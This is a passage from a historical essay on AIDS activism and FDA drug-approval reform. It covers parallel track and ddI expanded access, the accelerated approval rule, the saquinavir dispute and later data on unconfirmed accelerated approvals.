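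A doctor who wanted the drug for a patient had to show that the approved treatments were unsuitable or had failed, and that the patient could not join a trial. The doctor would report back much less information than a trial collects. A safety board would compare these reports with the trial results and could recommend stopping the program. Hospitals normally have their own ethics committees to approve research, but many community doctors had no access to one, so the draft proposed a single national panel that would include people with AIDS.

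### Why researchers feared it

Most researchers running NIAID's trials believed that patients volunteered mainly to get the drug. Parallel track guaranteed it, while a randomized trial gave them perhaps a one-in-two chance. The eligibility rules were supposed to keep patients who could join a trial out of parallel track, but a doctor who wanted to help a patient could presumably describe a long drive to the hospital as an undue hardship.

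Even with honest doctors, parallel track could also interfere with trials of other drugs. A patient who was ineligible for a trial of one drug might be an ideal volunteer for a trial of another. If that patient was already taking the first drug through parallel track, researchers would have to exclude them, ask them to stop taking it, or accept a result that was harder to interpret. Newton Hyslop, an investigator in New Orleans, also worried that the people who still volunteered for trials would no longer be typical of patients with the disease.

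The drugs themselves could also be dangerous. Robert Schooley of Massachusetts General Hospital said that small phase 1 studies had already missed the toxicity of several AIDS drugs. If thousands of people started a drug straight after phase 1, a side effect that occurred in one patient in a hundred would injure dozens of them before anyone understood it.

Activists answered the first objection by saying that the trials were recruiting badly even without competition. They had less to say about the other two. Larry Corey, who chaired the executive committee of NIAID's trials network, gave the plan a lukewarm endorsement. He argued that the truest form of access was finding out whether a drug worked and telling every practicing doctor how to use it.

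### The launch of ddI

Parallel track had its first test before the policy was finished. Bristol-Myers (later Bristol-Myers Squibb) was developing ddI, a drug that acts against HIV in much the same way as AZT. It was the first drug of this type since AZT to get through phase 1, and early results presented at a conference in Montreal in June 1989 suggested that it lacked AZT's worst side effects. Fauci named it as a likely first candidate for parallel track.

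The FDA and the company initially wanted a narrow release, while activists wanted ddI for anyone willing to take an informed risk. In late July they all met in New York, along with community doctors who treated AIDS patients every day. Normally only the FDA and the manufacturer took part in such talks. The group agreed that ddI should go to people with "no other options", and then spent about two months defining that phrase.

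On September 28, 1989, the secretary of health and human services announced that people who could not tolerate AZT could get ddI under a treatment IND, and that people who had become sicker on AZT could get it under an "open safety protocol", a study in which everyone receives the drug. Both groups had to show that they could not join a trial because they did not meet the entry criteria or lived too far away. NIAID would meanwhile run three trials with about 2,600 participants. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Widespread Use of Experimental AIDS Drug Approved*, two would compare ddI with AZT, one in patients with little experience of AZT and one in patients with long experience of it. The third would compare doses of ddI in people who could not tolerate AZT.

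Bristol-Myers provided ddI free of charge. National Academies Press' *Drug Innovation and the Pharmaceutical Industry* describes how the company renovated a building in Evansville, Indiana, and opened an information center there 35 days after the project began. A doctor called a toll-free number, received a binder of documents and sent back the forms. Within 72 hours of receiving them, the company either shipped a month's supply or told the doctor the patient did not qualify. It shipped the second month's supply only after the doctor reported on the patient's condition. Under the protocol in Veeva's *A Study of ddI in Patients with AIDS*, doctors were to examine and run laboratory tests on patients who had worsened on AZT every seven to ten days for the first two months, and to telephone the company about any adverse effect.

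These reports could reveal side effects. They could say little about whether ddI worked, because everyone in the program was taking it.

The company paid for the drug and the staff, and said the effort had delayed two of its antibiotics. But it also benefited, because most of the country's AIDS doctors learned to use ddI before it was on sale, a kind of promotion the law normally forbids. The FDA would also have found it awkward to reject a drug whose early release it had requested. Levi found that nobody in the talks seemed to have asked what ddI would cost after approval. Smaller companies could not have afforded such a program, and their executives worried about lawsuits from thousands of patients taking a poorly understood drug.

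Patients had to pay for the doctor's visits and laboratory tests that a trial would have covered, though some insurers helped. The National Academies concluded that this arrangement had virtually excluded poor people from a program meant to widen access. This exclusion led some activists to demand that the FDA approve drugs right after phase 1 if there was any sign that they worked, because insurers and public programs were more likely to pay for care with an approved drug. A group of San Francisco doctors formally petitioned the FDA to release ddI and a similar drug, ddC, based on laboratory tests.

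### Did expanded access empty the trials?

By June 1990, more than 9,000 people had received ddI through expanded access and about 1,000 had enrolled in the trials, according to *DDI Expanded Access Program May Be Affecting Enrollment*, in the drug-industry newsletter Pink Sheet. Thomas Merigan, a Stanford researcher, told a NIAID committee that enrollment across the three ddI trials had fallen from 40 to 60 patients a week to 11. The trials still needed about 1,600 volunteers, which would have taken about eight months at 50 a week but almost three years at 11. A trial of ddC had recruited three of a planned 300 patients.

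Merigan thought expanded access had probably delayed the approval of both drugs. He still supported the policy but wanted the trials to fill up first. According to the Pink Sheet, Daniel Hoth, who ran NIAID's AIDS program, replied that the ddI trials had enrolled patients in their first six months at least as quickly as any earlier AIDS trial. He thought enrollment had fallen recently because more patients were content to take AZT, now that new studies had shown that a lower dose worked as well as the original and was much less toxic.

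Stephen Carter of Bristol-Myers Squibb mainly blamed the press. In March 1990 newspapers had reported that patients in the expanded access program were dying at a much higher rate than patients in the trials, and a Harvard faculty member had called the death rates "an absolute disgrace". The comparison was close to meaningless, since many people were in expanded access because they were too sick for a trial. But Carter said it frightened off volunteers, and he dated the worst of the decline from that month.

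The timing fits Hoth's and Carter's explanations better, because a simple loss of volunteers to expanded access should have hurt enrollment from the beginning. But some researchers were already complaining of poor enrollment in November 1989, so even the early record is disputed. The ddC trial is more worrying, because it fits the prediction that expanded access to one drug would use up volunteers for trials of another.

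The program also departed from its design by opening several weeks before the trials, because NIAID had its trials ready but no ddI to give the volunteers. Thousands of patients signed up in the meantime. Fauci objected that this was not parallel track but "a head start." The trials' strict entry criteria made matters worse by excluding many people with advanced disease, whose only remaining option was the program. Bristol-Myers said its records showed that the people in the program had been unable to join a trial.

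Researchers could have settled some of this by tracking why patients chose one route or the other. But Corey pointed out, in Pink Sheet's *Bristol-Myers Dear Doctor Letter Will Warn of ddI-Associated Pancreatitis*, that the draft policy assigned no one to measure the effects of parallel track and provided no money for it. After two years of argument over whether early access would ruin the trials, the government gave thousands of people early access without measuring whether it did.

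### What ddI did for patients

Early hopes that ddI would be a gentle drug faded when longer studies found that it could damage the nerves in the hands and feet and cause pancreatitis, an inflammation of the pancreas that was rare but sometimes fatal. In March 1990 the company wrote to warn doctors about pancreatitis. An extended phase 1 study of 58 patients, which Pink Sheet summarized that year, found that patients generally tolerated ddI at less than 9.6 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, but that both problems were frequent above that dose. Carter said that pancreatitis was less common in the expanded access program than in phase 1. In this case, at least, the small early studies had detected the danger, although not before the program opened.

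An advisory committee backed ddI in July 1991, and the FDA approved it in October. As BioWorld reported, this was the first time the agency had based such an approval on a surrogate endpoint, in this case the CD4 count. The evidence came partly from a trial that kept some patients on AZT and switched others from AZT to ddI. After eight weeks, CD4 counts were still falling in the AZT group and had risen by about 15 cells per cubic millimeter in the ddI group. This was a very small gain, since a healthy adult has at least 500.

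The CD4 count was a fair guide in this case. In 1992 the same trial showed that patients who switched to ddI did only modestly better than those who stayed on AZT. ACT UP's Mark Harrington, who had worked for early access, reconsidered after the results came in. Harrington (1996) argued that researchers should have run a much larger trial in 1989, which would have made parallel track unnecessary and given the answer in six months instead of three years.

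He may be right about patients who could still take AZT. But half the volunteers in his larger trial would have stayed on a drug that was failing them, which activists had been trying to prevent. People who could not tolerate AZT could not have joined a trial comparing ddI with it. The NIH later noted that ddI was at first the only treatment available to them that could slow the disease.

Sources give different figures for how many people took ddI outside the trials before the FDA approved it. Harrington gives 16,000, the FDA's *Expanded Access and Expedited Approval of New Therapies Related to HIV/AIDS* more than 21,000, and both BioWorld and the NIH more than 23,000. Some of the lower figures may date from before the program closed. Even 16,000 is about six times the number the three trials were meant to enroll. Some of these patients must have lived longer because of the program, and some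 who died of pancreatitis might otherwise have lived a little longer. The program had no comparison group, so nobody can say how many lives it lengthened or shortened.

The formal parallel track policy became final only in April 1992, and companies hardly used it. According to the FDA, the only drug submitted under it was d4T, which was of the same type as ddI. Other companies gave out their drugs through older arrangements that required less paperwork. About 12,000 people received d4T through parallel track. The d4T program was better designed than the one for ddI because it compared two doses, which showed that the lower one was safer. In 1990, ACT UP had asked for a similar program, which it called "middle track".

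### The accelerated approval rule

The FDA had approved ddI on a surrogate endpoint before it had a rule for doing so. David Kessler, who had succeeded Young as commissioner, proposed one in April 1992, and the agency published the final version, *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biological Drug Product Regulations; Accelerated Approval* (1992), on December 11. The rule is also known as Subpart H, from its place in the regulations.

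Accelerated approval covered drugs for any serious or life-threatening illness if they offered patients a meaningful benefit over existing treatments. The company could rely on a surrogate endpoint that was "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. The FDA explained that this judgment had to rest on evidence, for example about how the disease develops or the effects of other treatments, and that showing a drug did something in the body was not enough.

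This standard requires more than a guess but less than proof. The FDA already accepted some surrogates as proven. It would approve a drug that lowered blood pressure without waiting to count strokes, because earlier trials had shown that lowering blood pressure with drugs prevents strokes. In 1992, nobody had shown that raising CD4 counts with drugs prevents AIDS deaths. Patients fell ill as their counts dropped, so it was reasonable to expect that a drug that raised the count would help. But a low count might simply accompany the damage HIV does without causing it, in which case raising the count a little would not treat the disease.

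A company that received early approval had to run a confirmatory trial. If the trial showed no benefit, or the company did not pursue it diligently, the FDA could take the drug off the market through a quicker procedure than usual. The rule also let the agency restrict who could supply a drug that was effective but dangerous.

So the rule let part of the proof come after a drug went on sale. Harrington thought a company would have little incentive to finish the work once its drug was on sale. He also doubted that the FDA would ever remove an approved drug unless its side effects were "truly ghoulish". Patients who believed in the drug would object, and without a finished trial the agency could not prove them wrong.

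Paul Leber, who ran the FDA division that reviewed drugs for the brain, argued that the rule was inconsistent with the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, according to Pink Sheet's *FDA Accelerated Approval Reg Is Inconsistent with FD&C Act*. The act required "substantial evidence" that a drug worked, while the rule referred to making "promising" treatments available as early as possible. Leber would have to apply the rule to Alzheimer's drugs, for which nobody had a measure as plausible as the CD4 count. Public Citizen's Health Research Group also opposed the rule. The FDA replied that the rule covered only a limited set of drugs and would not put large numbers of ineffective drugs on the market.

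The agency acted on the proposal before it was final. In April 1992, a week after Kessler published it, an advisory committee backed ddC for use with AZT. BioWorld reported that Kessler told the meeting the remaining public comment period was "only a technicality". The FDA approved ddC in June.

The evidence for ddC was poor. In the only solid trial of the drug, twice as many patients had died in the first year on ddC alone as on AZT, according to Harrington. The case for combining the two drugs came from a small study that split its patients among six regimens, leaving too few in each to show much. Roche, the manufacturer, had run an expanded access program since 1990, but at first only for people for whom both AZT and ddI had failed. Many others bought ddC from underground suppliers. When the FDA tested samples, some pills contained no ddC and some had ten times the recommended dose, enough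 to cause permanent nerve damage. The danger of these pills was a reason to get an official product to patients quickly, but it wasn't evidence that ddC worked.

### User fees

The FDA had also long been short of reviewers. For decades it had asked Congress to let it charge drug companies for reviews, and the companies had resisted because they expected the government to spend the money on something else. In 1992 the two sides agreed that companies would pay, the FDA would commit to deadlines, and the fees would add to the agency's budget without replacing public money. Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act that October without recorded opposition. The fee for a full application was about $100,000 in the first year, when the FDA estimated that each month of delay cost a company $10 million.

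The average time from application to approval fell from about 31 months in the eight years before the law to about 21 months in 1993–96. The number of reviewers grew by 77 percent over the law's first eight years. Most of the improvement plausibly came from the extra staff, although the deadlines and better-prepared applications also helped.

AIDS groups had campaigned for the law, but it mostly helped people with other diseases, whose drugs had been waiting behind AIDS drugs for review. The FDA had given AIDS drugs top priority in 1987. It had approved AZT in three and a half months, and ddI and ddC in six months each, all before any company paid a fee. The law was also the least risky of the reforms, at least on paper, because it sped up the FDA's review without lowering the standard of evidence.

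### Allies of convenience

AIDS activists shared the goal of a faster FDA with powerful government officials and free-market writers. The 1988 rules had come partly from Vice President George Bush's task force on deregulation. In 1989 a presidential committee under Louis Lasagna, a pharmacologist and longtime critic of slow approvals, was reviewing how the government approved cancer and AIDS drugs. From 1989 Vice President Dan Quayle chaired the Council on Competitiveness, a White House body that tried to reduce the regulatory burden on business and also took up drug approval. Free-market writers had wanted to loosen the 1962 law since Sam Peltzman's study in the 1970s.

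Activists gave deregulators human examples to go with their drug-lag statistics, and in return got a hearing from Republican administrations that had otherwise done little for gay men. The National Academies called the Reagan administration a "sympathetic (if ironic) partner".

Lasagna said in August 1990 that delays in approving cancer and AIDS drugs cost thousands of lives a year. This is hard to believe for AIDS, because very few drugs against HIV had reached the stage where the FDA could delay them, and the most promising one was already being given away by its maker. The estimate may have been sounder for cancer.

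ACT UP and its free-market partners agreed about speed but little else. The free-market critics still wanted to repeal the 1962 efficacy requirement, and ACT UP did not. ACT UP's program, *A National AIDS Treatment Research Agenda*, asked for full voting seats on every body that chose drugs or designed trials, including ethics committees, the FDA's advisory committees and Lasagna's committee. This was a demand for more public control over research, and a deregulator would not have wanted most of it. In July 1990 Fauci agreed to put activists on all the committees of NIAID's trials network. Activists also wanted lower prices and public money for treatment, and they attacked Burroughs Wellcome over the price of AZT until the company cut it by 20 percent in 1989.

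The White House did not reliably support early access. Pink Sheet's *Parallel track regulations* reports a complaint by one of NIAID's advisory committees that the parallel track policy had been held up for over a year in the Office of Management and Budget, which reviewed new regulations for the president. Accelerated approval went from proposal to final rule in eight months. It let companies sell their drugs sooner, whereas parallel track placed duties on them and earned them nothing. The administration may have had other reasons for the difference in speed, but it is what one would expect from people who thought of the FDA mainly as a cost to business.

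### Who deserves the credit

In October 2018, Johns Hopkins University held a reunion for the thirtieth anniversary of the protest at the FDA. POZ reported that Kessler's remarks there seemed to suggest the agency would have approved the new drugs in due time, with or without activists. Peter Staley, who had climbed onto the front of the FDA building in 1988, complained to the magazine that this history was one-sided and left the activists out. He pointed out that Kessler had arrived in 1990, after many of the reforms, and had not mentioned parallel track. Kessler's remarks are available only in a paraphrase by a writer who admired the activists, so Kessler may have meant something milder.

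Staley has the better case on parallel track. ACT UP designed it, spent a year persuading Fauci and helped to write the terms for ddI. FDA officials could reply that they had always had the legal power to do this. Ellen Cooper, who led the agency's side of the ddI talks, thought the existing rules were flexible enough, companies had been running open safety studies since the 1970s, and the ddI program needed no new regulation. But before 1989 the FDA had not used that power to send an AIDS drug to thousands of people straight after phase 1, and it is hard to see why it would have started without pressure. Activists were also lucky in their opponents, since Fauci and Young each wanted to be the one who helped them and Bristol-Myers was willing to cooperate.

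Kessler's view is stronger for accelerated approval, which had several origins. Senators had proposed a "conditional release" of drugs in the 1970s, the White House wanted faster approvals, and Kessler's FDA worked out the legal standard. Activists pushed for the use of CD4 counts, and the need for ddI gave the agency its first case. Activists probably brought the rule forward by some years but may have had less effect on its wording. The user-fee law was mainly a deal between the FDA and the drug industry, with AIDS groups among its supporters.

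Protest also could not have produced drugs that did not exist. Government and company scientists found AZT, ddI and ddC, and activists influenced how soon patients could take them. About 20,000 people got ddI roughly two years earlier as a result, though the drug had a modest effect.

### A backlash by a minority

Congress had tightened drug regulation after the poisonings of the 1930s and again in 1962 after thalidomide. The National Academies noted that the changes of 1989 to 1992 were the first radical ones prompted by organized patients instead of a fatal drug. In that sense, they were a backlash against the caution of the 1962 law by people it was supposed to protect.

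The activists' campaign was not a backlash in the usual sense of a broad public turning against a policy. Only a handful of ACT UP's members took part in the ddI talks. Many members of Congress and consumer advocates thought the FDA under Young was already too lax, and most Americans had no reason to think about phase 2 trials.

A small group could win because its members cared far more than anyone else. A man with a CD4 count of 50 would spend his evenings learning how trials worked, and would go to jail if it helped. Weaker evidence might hurt mostly future patients, who would take a drug without knowing whether it worked, and they didn't know they would be affected. The researchers who could have spoken for them depended on Fauci for their grants, and few wanted to argue in public against giving a drug to the dying.

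Nobody had elected the negotiators, whom Levi describes as individuals who got into the room through intelligence and force of personality. Activists outside the room soon questioned some of the terms and the people who had helped write them. One negotiator wondered whether certain changes to the ddI rules were good policy or just met his own medical needs. Patients with other diseases had hardly any part in the discussions. Schultz had warned in 1989 that someone would argue for extending whatever the FDA did for AIDS to these patients, and the 1992 accelerated approval rule covered every serious disease.

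## Activists ask for stronger evidence, 1993 to 1997

Accelerated approval depended on the idea that drugs that raised CD4 counts would probably help patients. In April 1993 British and French researchers announced that early AZT treatment had kept CD4 counts higher for three years without helping people live longer. Some activists who had campaigned for faster approval were already losing faith in the new drugs, and they began to ask the FDA for stronger evidence.

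### Two trials of early AZT

Doctors gave AZT to people who felt well largely because of ACTG 019, a trial run by NIAID's AIDS Clinical Trials Group (ACTG). *Zidovudine in asymptomatic human immunodeficiency virus infection* (1990), which uses AZT's generic name, reported the results. The trial enrolled 1,338 people who had HIV but no symptoms, and whose CD4 counts were below 500. After an average of 55 weeks, 33 people on the placebo had developed AIDS, against 11 on a low dose of AZT and 14 on a high dose. AZT also raised CD4 counts. The investigators ended the comparison in 1989 and offered everyone the drug. They called AZT safe and effective for people like those enrolled, but said they did not yet know whether it would lengthen patients' lives.

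The Concorde trial ran for much longer. *Concorde* (Concorde Coordinating Committee, 1994) reported on 1,749 people without symptoms in Britain, Ireland and France. Investigators randomly assigned 877 of them to take AZT at once and 872 to take a placebo. People in the placebo group could start AZT when they became ill or, from October 1989, when their CD4 counts stayed low. The trial therefore compared early treatment with deferred treatment, not with no treatment. Before they became ill, people in the early group spent 81 percent of their time on AZT, and those in the deferred group 16 percent.

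Half the participants were in the trial for at least 3.3 years. By the end, 176 people in the early group and 171 in the deferred group had developed AIDS or died. Ninety-six people in the early group died, compared with 76 in the deferred group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Fifteen of the early group's deaths and seven of the deferred group's were from causes such as overdoses and accidents that probably had nothing to do with HIV or AZT. Concorde made it very unlikely that early AZT saved many lives, though it did not show that early treatment caused deaths.

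The two trials agree better than their conclusions suggest. In Concorde's first year, people on AZT fell ill less often, mostly because they had fewer of the milder illnesses. That advantage then disappeared. ACTG 019 had stopped at about the point where AZT looked best. *The duration of zidovudine benefit in persons with asymptomatic HIV infection* later reported on ACTG 019 participants followed for up to four and a half years. It found that the delay in developing AIDS shrank over time, and that people who had started on AZT lived no longer than those who had started on the placebo.

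### How a drug can raise CD4 counts without prolonging life

Three months into Concorde, the median CD4 count had risen by 20 cells in the early group and fallen by 9 in the deferred group. The gap of about 30 cells lasted for three years and was far too consistent to be chance. But in the second year, counts in both groups were falling by 50 to 60 cells a year, so the gap equaled only about six months of decline.

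Within three years, 18 percent of each group had developed AIDS or died. If AZT had delayed the disease by six months, the figure for the early group might have been roughly 15 percent. The trial was not quite large enough to rule out such a small benefit.

The investigators suggested that the rise in CD4 cells was too small and brief to matter, or that AZT moved poorly functioning cells into the blood, where they added to the count but did little. AZT also had drawbacks that a CD4 count does not measure. In the early group, 99 people stopped taking their capsules because of side effects, compared with 38 in the deferred group. HIV also usually became resistant to AZT when people took it alone.

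A low CD4 count still predicted illness, but AZT had raised the count without improving people's prospects by as much. The *Concorde* investigators warned that they might have stopped the trial early and declared AZT a success if they had judged it by how long CD4 counts took to fall to a certain level.

A companion trial to ACTG 019 had similar results in healthier people. *A comparison of immediate with deferred zidovudine therapy for asymptomatic HIV-infected adults* (1995) reported that AZT slowed the decline in CD4 counts among 1,637 people whose counts started at 500 or more. After almost five years, 81 people in the deferred group had developed AIDS or died, compared with 81 and 74 in the two groups that took AZT from the start.

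### TAG and the loss of faith

The activists who pressed hardest for better evidence belonged to the Treatment Action Group (TAG), founded in January 1992 by about a dozen members of ACT UP New York's Treatment and Data Committee. TAG's *Annals of Crisis* says infighting in ACT UP was distracting the founders from research and treatment. Some ACT UP members also distrusted the committee's close relations with government scientists.

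The split was not about standards of evidence. Within a week, eight TAG members chained themselves to trucks outside a drug company to protest its prices. That April, Mark Harrington, one of TAG's founders, voted to approve ddC as the patients' representative on the FDA's advisory committee. He admitted in *Ten Texts on Saquinavir* (2001) that he had seen no evidence that ddC was safe and effective. He had gone along with the majority of activists, who had met in a hotel room the night before and wanted the drug approved.

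Roche, which made ddC, had promised confirmatory trials but did not carry them out. A government trial, ACTG 155, tested the drug instead, giving AZT, ddC or both to 1,001 people who had already taken AZT for at least six months. The combination worked no better overall than either drug alone and was about 50 percent more toxic.

Margaret Fischl, who had led the original AZT trial, presented the results in Berlin in June 1993. She emphasized an unplanned analysis of one subgroup, in which the combination seemed to help. David Barr, by then at the AIDS organization Gay Men's Health Crisis, recalls in Harrington's *TAG at 20 Part II* that he, Harrington and two others shouted at her until she conceded that the planned analysis showed no benefit.

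In May 1994 TAG's Gregg Gonsalves sat on the committee that reviewed d4T, and he could not bring himself to vote for it. According to Harrington, an FDA official told the committee's chair, in answer to her questions, that evidence was allowed but not required.

### The dispute over saquinavir

The next drug was saquinavir, also from Roche. It was the first protease inhibitor, a drug that blocks an enzyme HIV needs to finish making infectious copies of itself. AZT, ddI, ddC and d4T all attacked an earlier step, so a new type of drug was exciting.

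The evidence was thin, however. In ACTG 229, 302 people who had already taken AZT received AZT and ddC, AZT and saquinavir, or all three drugs for 24 weeks. CD4 counts rose by at least 25 cells or 25 percent in 63 percent of the people on three drugs, compared with 33 percent of those on AZT and ddC. Two people died, far too few to show whether saquinavir helped people live longer. Only about 4 percent of each dose of saquinavir reached the bloodstream, and Roche had not found the highest dose that people could tolerate.

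Roche nevertheless prepared to seek accelerated approval. On June 16, 1994, activists from TAG and three other AIDS organizations wrote to the FDA's commissioner, David Kessler, urging him not to invite an application yet. Treatment Action Group's *Letter to David Kessler* (1994) said that a poorly tested drug put patients in a "deadly double bind", because people who refused it would lose time they could have had if it worked, and people who took it would risk harm for nothing if it didn't.

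In the letter, the activists also pointed out that Roche had broken its promise about ddC. They warned that approval could spoil later research, because investigators would feel obliged to compare every new protease inhibitor with saquinavir. A trial could then show that a new drug matched saquinavir without showing whether it was any better than a placebo.

Peter Staley, a TAG founder, also argued in POZ that early approval favored patients like himself. As a well-informed white man with a specialist doctor, he could make educated guesses about new drugs. In the public clinics of New York, Newark and Miami, patients generally got AZT until they could not tolerate it or died. Most doctors, he wrote, would not bother with the newer drugs without proof that they helped.

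Martin Delaney of Project Inform led the opposition. He thought protease inhibitors should reach patients as quickly as possible, even if nobody knew how well they worked. *TAG, ACT UP in Hot Fax War* (Thomas, 1994) quoted Project Inform's statement, which called it "a major step backward" to slow approvals because of questions about how best to use the drugs. More than 50 organizations joined the campaign to preserve accelerated approval. Their members also feared that a higher standard would discourage companies from working on AIDS at all. Jeff Getty of ACT UP Golden Gate, in San Francisco, said his medicine cabinet had a space that he had expected a protease inhibitor to fill by November.

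The argument became vicious. An unsigned circular called TAG's members a "genocidal, patriarchal elite", and the financial weekly Barron's covered the dispute under the headline "Do We Have Too Many Drugs for AIDS?" TAG had not shown its letter to most other activists before sending it, which Harrington later called a mistake. Spencer Cox, a TAG member, gave critics more to quote against the group when he told Time that activists had been naive and that "there are standards for a reason."

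But the two sides disagreed less than their faxes suggested. TAG still supported accelerated approval and expanded access. It wanted a trial that could measure survival to be well under way before the FDA approved a drug on surrogate endpoints, so that no other company could do what Roche had done with ddC.

In September 1994, the FDA's advisory committee held a two-day hearing and largely agreed with this. It recommended that companies submit detailed plans for confirmatory trials before approval and finish the trials by a deadline. Paul Meier, a statistician on the committee, shared Harrington's doubts that the FDA would take approved drugs off the market. Kessler replied, according to BioWorld, that the agency had "the resolve to put the genie back into the bottle". But he had said the day before that nobody was asking him to remove the existing AIDS drugs, which gave some support to Meier's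 doubts.

Staley later said the FDA had already told Roche it was applying too soon, so the letter may not have changed the date of approval. Roche enlarged one of its trials to more than 3,000 people and applied in late summer 1995. By then Harrington thought the company had largely met TAG's conditions, and TAG supported approval.

### Who was right about saquinavir

Harrington argued that the delay was lucky. If the FDA had approved the weak version of saquinavir in 1994, thousands of people would have taken it, and their virus might have become resistant to the stronger protease inhibitors that arrived in 1996. A small trial, ACTG 333, provides some evidence for this. When people who had taken saquinavir for about two years switched to indinavir, one of the stronger drugs, the amount of virus in their blood fell by about three quarters on average. In people new to protease inhibitors,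 indinavir could reduce it by 99 percent.

But TAG's letter did not cite resistance as a reason, and the delay also harmed patients. Results in 1996 showed that even saquinavir prolonged life in people with advanced disease when they took it with an older drug. Steve Visscher, who had started it through Roche's compassionate use program, said in POZ's *Protease Inhibited* that he could have died waiting for the other drugs. Roche's medical director also said the drug "saved lives" when activists attacked the company in 1997 for selling a dose that was too low.

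Both arguments can be true, because they apply to different patients. Waiting for a better drug was usually safe for a person with 300 CD4 cells, but not for someone with 30. TAG allowed for this in its letter by proposing to give saquinavir outside the trial to anyone who had fewer than 50 CD4 cells or for whom the standard drugs had failed. Delaney's side also wanted those people to have it. Roche did not open an expanded access program until mid-1995, and many of the people who needed the drug most must have died by then.

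### Trials that activists designed

In its letter, TAG also proposed a different kind of trial, which it called a "large, simple trial". About 18,000 people with CD4 counts below 500 would take saquinavir or a placebo for two to five years, and investigators would mainly record who developed AIDS or died.

The trial had to be large because the drug's effect might be small. Researchers were comparing new drugs with AZT instead of a placebo, which made the likely differences smaller, but they generally did not enlarge their trials to compensate. Suppose a quarter of patients on the standard treatment will get worse within a year. By the usual formula, investigators need about 200 people in each group to have a 90 percent chance of detecting a drug that halves this risk, and about 2,650 if the drug reduces it by 15 percent. One of Roche's saquinavir trials had about 300 people in each group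 and could reliably detect only a reduction of about half, but the best result so far from a trial in similar patients was a reduction of about 15 percent.

Cox, Davidson and colleagues (1994) wrote in *A Report to the FDA Antiviral Drugs Advisory Committee* that researchers kept looking for home runs, but that the available drugs might be singles or doubles, and that several of these together could still add up to a major benefit.

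ACT UP had demanded an end to placebo trials in 1988, so TAG's use of a placebo shocked many activists. But TAG's design didn't require anyone to go without treatment. All volunteers could take whatever approved AIDS drugs they and their doctors chose, so they would no longer need to take other medicines in secret. The trial tested whether adding the new drug helped.

TAG also wanted to learn more from expanded access. It suggested randomly assigning patients to different doses, as Bristol-Myers Squibb had done with d4T. Roche used a lottery to decide who would get its limited supply of saquinavir, which created two comparable groups. Roche could have compared how long the winners and losers survived, at almost no risk to anyone, but it did not collect the data.

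The 18,000-person trial never took place. It would have been expensive, and Roche rejected it. It probably would have collapsed anyway, because much stronger drugs became available within two years and few people would have stayed on the placebo. TAG had prepared for modestly effective drugs, but this time the large advance that critics had hoped for arrived.

### The ritonavir trial and the new drugs

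Abbott Laboratories tested its protease inhibitor ritonavir using a smaller version of TAG's design, which Cox had suggested. People with advanced AIDS took ritonavir or a placebo along with the older drugs of their choice. In February 1996 Abbott announced that ritonavir had halved the risk of death over six months. Harrington called this the clearest evidence for any new HIV drug since the original AZT trial.

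By then researchers also had a better surrogate endpoint. New tests could directly measure viral load, the amount of HIV in the blood. In January 1995 David Ho and colleagues in New York reported that ritonavir could reduce viral load by 99 percent within two weeks. The weakest of the older drugs, ddC, reduced it by about two thirds.

Even ritonavir stopped working quickly when people took it alone, because HIV makes many copying errors and some of them produce resistant virus. A copy is much less likely to resist several drugs at once. If one copy in 10,000 resisted each of three drugs, and the chances were independent, only one in a trillion would resist all three. Many earlier trials, including ACTG 155, had added one new drug to AZT after AZT had probably stopped working, so patients were taking only one effective drug at a time.

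The FDA approved Roche's saquinavir in early December 1995, about 90 days after the company applied, which was then a record. It approved Abbott's ritonavir on March 1, 1996, after about ten weeks, and Merck's indinavir on March 13, after six weeks. The FDA gave saquinavir and indinavir accelerated approval based on surrogate endpoints, and gave ritonavir full approval because Abbott could show that it kept people alive.

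### Why deaths fell

In 1995, 50,798 Americans died of AIDS, according to Harrington's *TAG at 20 Part II*. The number fell to roughly 38,000 in 1996 and 22,000 in 1997, about 42,000 fewer deaths over the two years than if the number had stayed at its 1995 level. Better use of the older drugs and better prevention of infections explain some of the fall, but drug combinations that included a protease inhibitor were probably the main cause.

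Faster approval alone had not reduced deaths. The FDA had approved ddI, ddC and d4T quickly between 1991 and 1994, but deaths kept rising. They fell when the drugs became much better. Most of the credit for that belongs to the scientists who designed protease inhibitors, measured viral load and worked out how to combine drugs.

But speed mattered a great deal once the FDA had good drugs to approve. If it had taken 21 months to approve ritonavir and indinavir, about the average for all new drugs at the time, most patients would have waited until late 1997, and a large share of those 42,000 people might have died. This comparison probably overstates what the activists achieved, because the FDA had approved AZT quickly before any of their reforms. Even under the old rules, it would very likely have hurried a drug that halved deaths.

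Accelerated approval itself made the most difference with indinavir. Merck had only surrogate data in March 1996, and results from the large trial that showed indinavir prolonged life did not come out until the following year. Many people could not tolerate ritonavir, so having indinavir a year earlier probably saved many lives, perhaps thousands. The same rule had also let Roche sell ddC for years without finding out whether it worked.

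## What faster approval delivered and the patient campaigns that followed, 1997 to 2026

HIV suited accelerated approval unusually well. The amount of virus in the blood tracked illness and survival so closely that the FDA came to accept it as grounds for full approval. Few other fatal diseases have such a reliable measure. Companies later used accelerated approval mostly for cancer drugs. Patients with muscular dystrophy, Alzheimer's, ALS and Huntington's disease asked the FDA to move just as quickly for them, borrowing ACT UP's argument that delay kills, often with weak evidence that the drug they wanted would help.

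### The record in numbers

The inspector general of the federal health department counted 278 accelerated approvals between 1992 and the end of 2021. For 104 of them, the company had not finished its confirmatory trials. Many of those 104 approvals were recent, but 35 had at least one trial that had missed its planned completion date. From 2018 to 2021, Medicare and Medicaid spent more than $18 billion on drugs with overdue trials.

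Cancer drugs make up the vast majority of accelerated approvals, according to Axios' *Fast-tracked cancer drugs often fail to prove benefit* (2024). In April 2024, Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff of Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital published a count in the medical journal JAMA of every cancer use that the FDA had approved under the rule from 2013 to 2023. They searched FDA records, company press releases, a trial registry and journal articles, and found 129 uses of 59 drugs. There are more uses than drugs because a company can win approval for the same drug in several cancers, as AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024) explains.

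Forty-six of the approvals dated from 2013 to 2017, so the companies had had more than five years to confirm them. AACR's *Fewer Than Half of Accelerated Approval Drugs Showed Clinical Benefit* (2024), a summary from the American Association for Cancer Research, gives the results after a median of 6.3 years:

| Outcome of the 46 approvals | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Converted to full approval | 63% | 29 |
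| Withdrawn | 22% | 10 |
| Still unresolved | 15% | 7 |
| Showed a clinical benefit in a confirmatory trial | 43% | 20 |

The researchers counted longer survival or better quality of life as a clinical benefit. The table therefore implies that at least nine uses received full approval without a demonstrated improvement in either.

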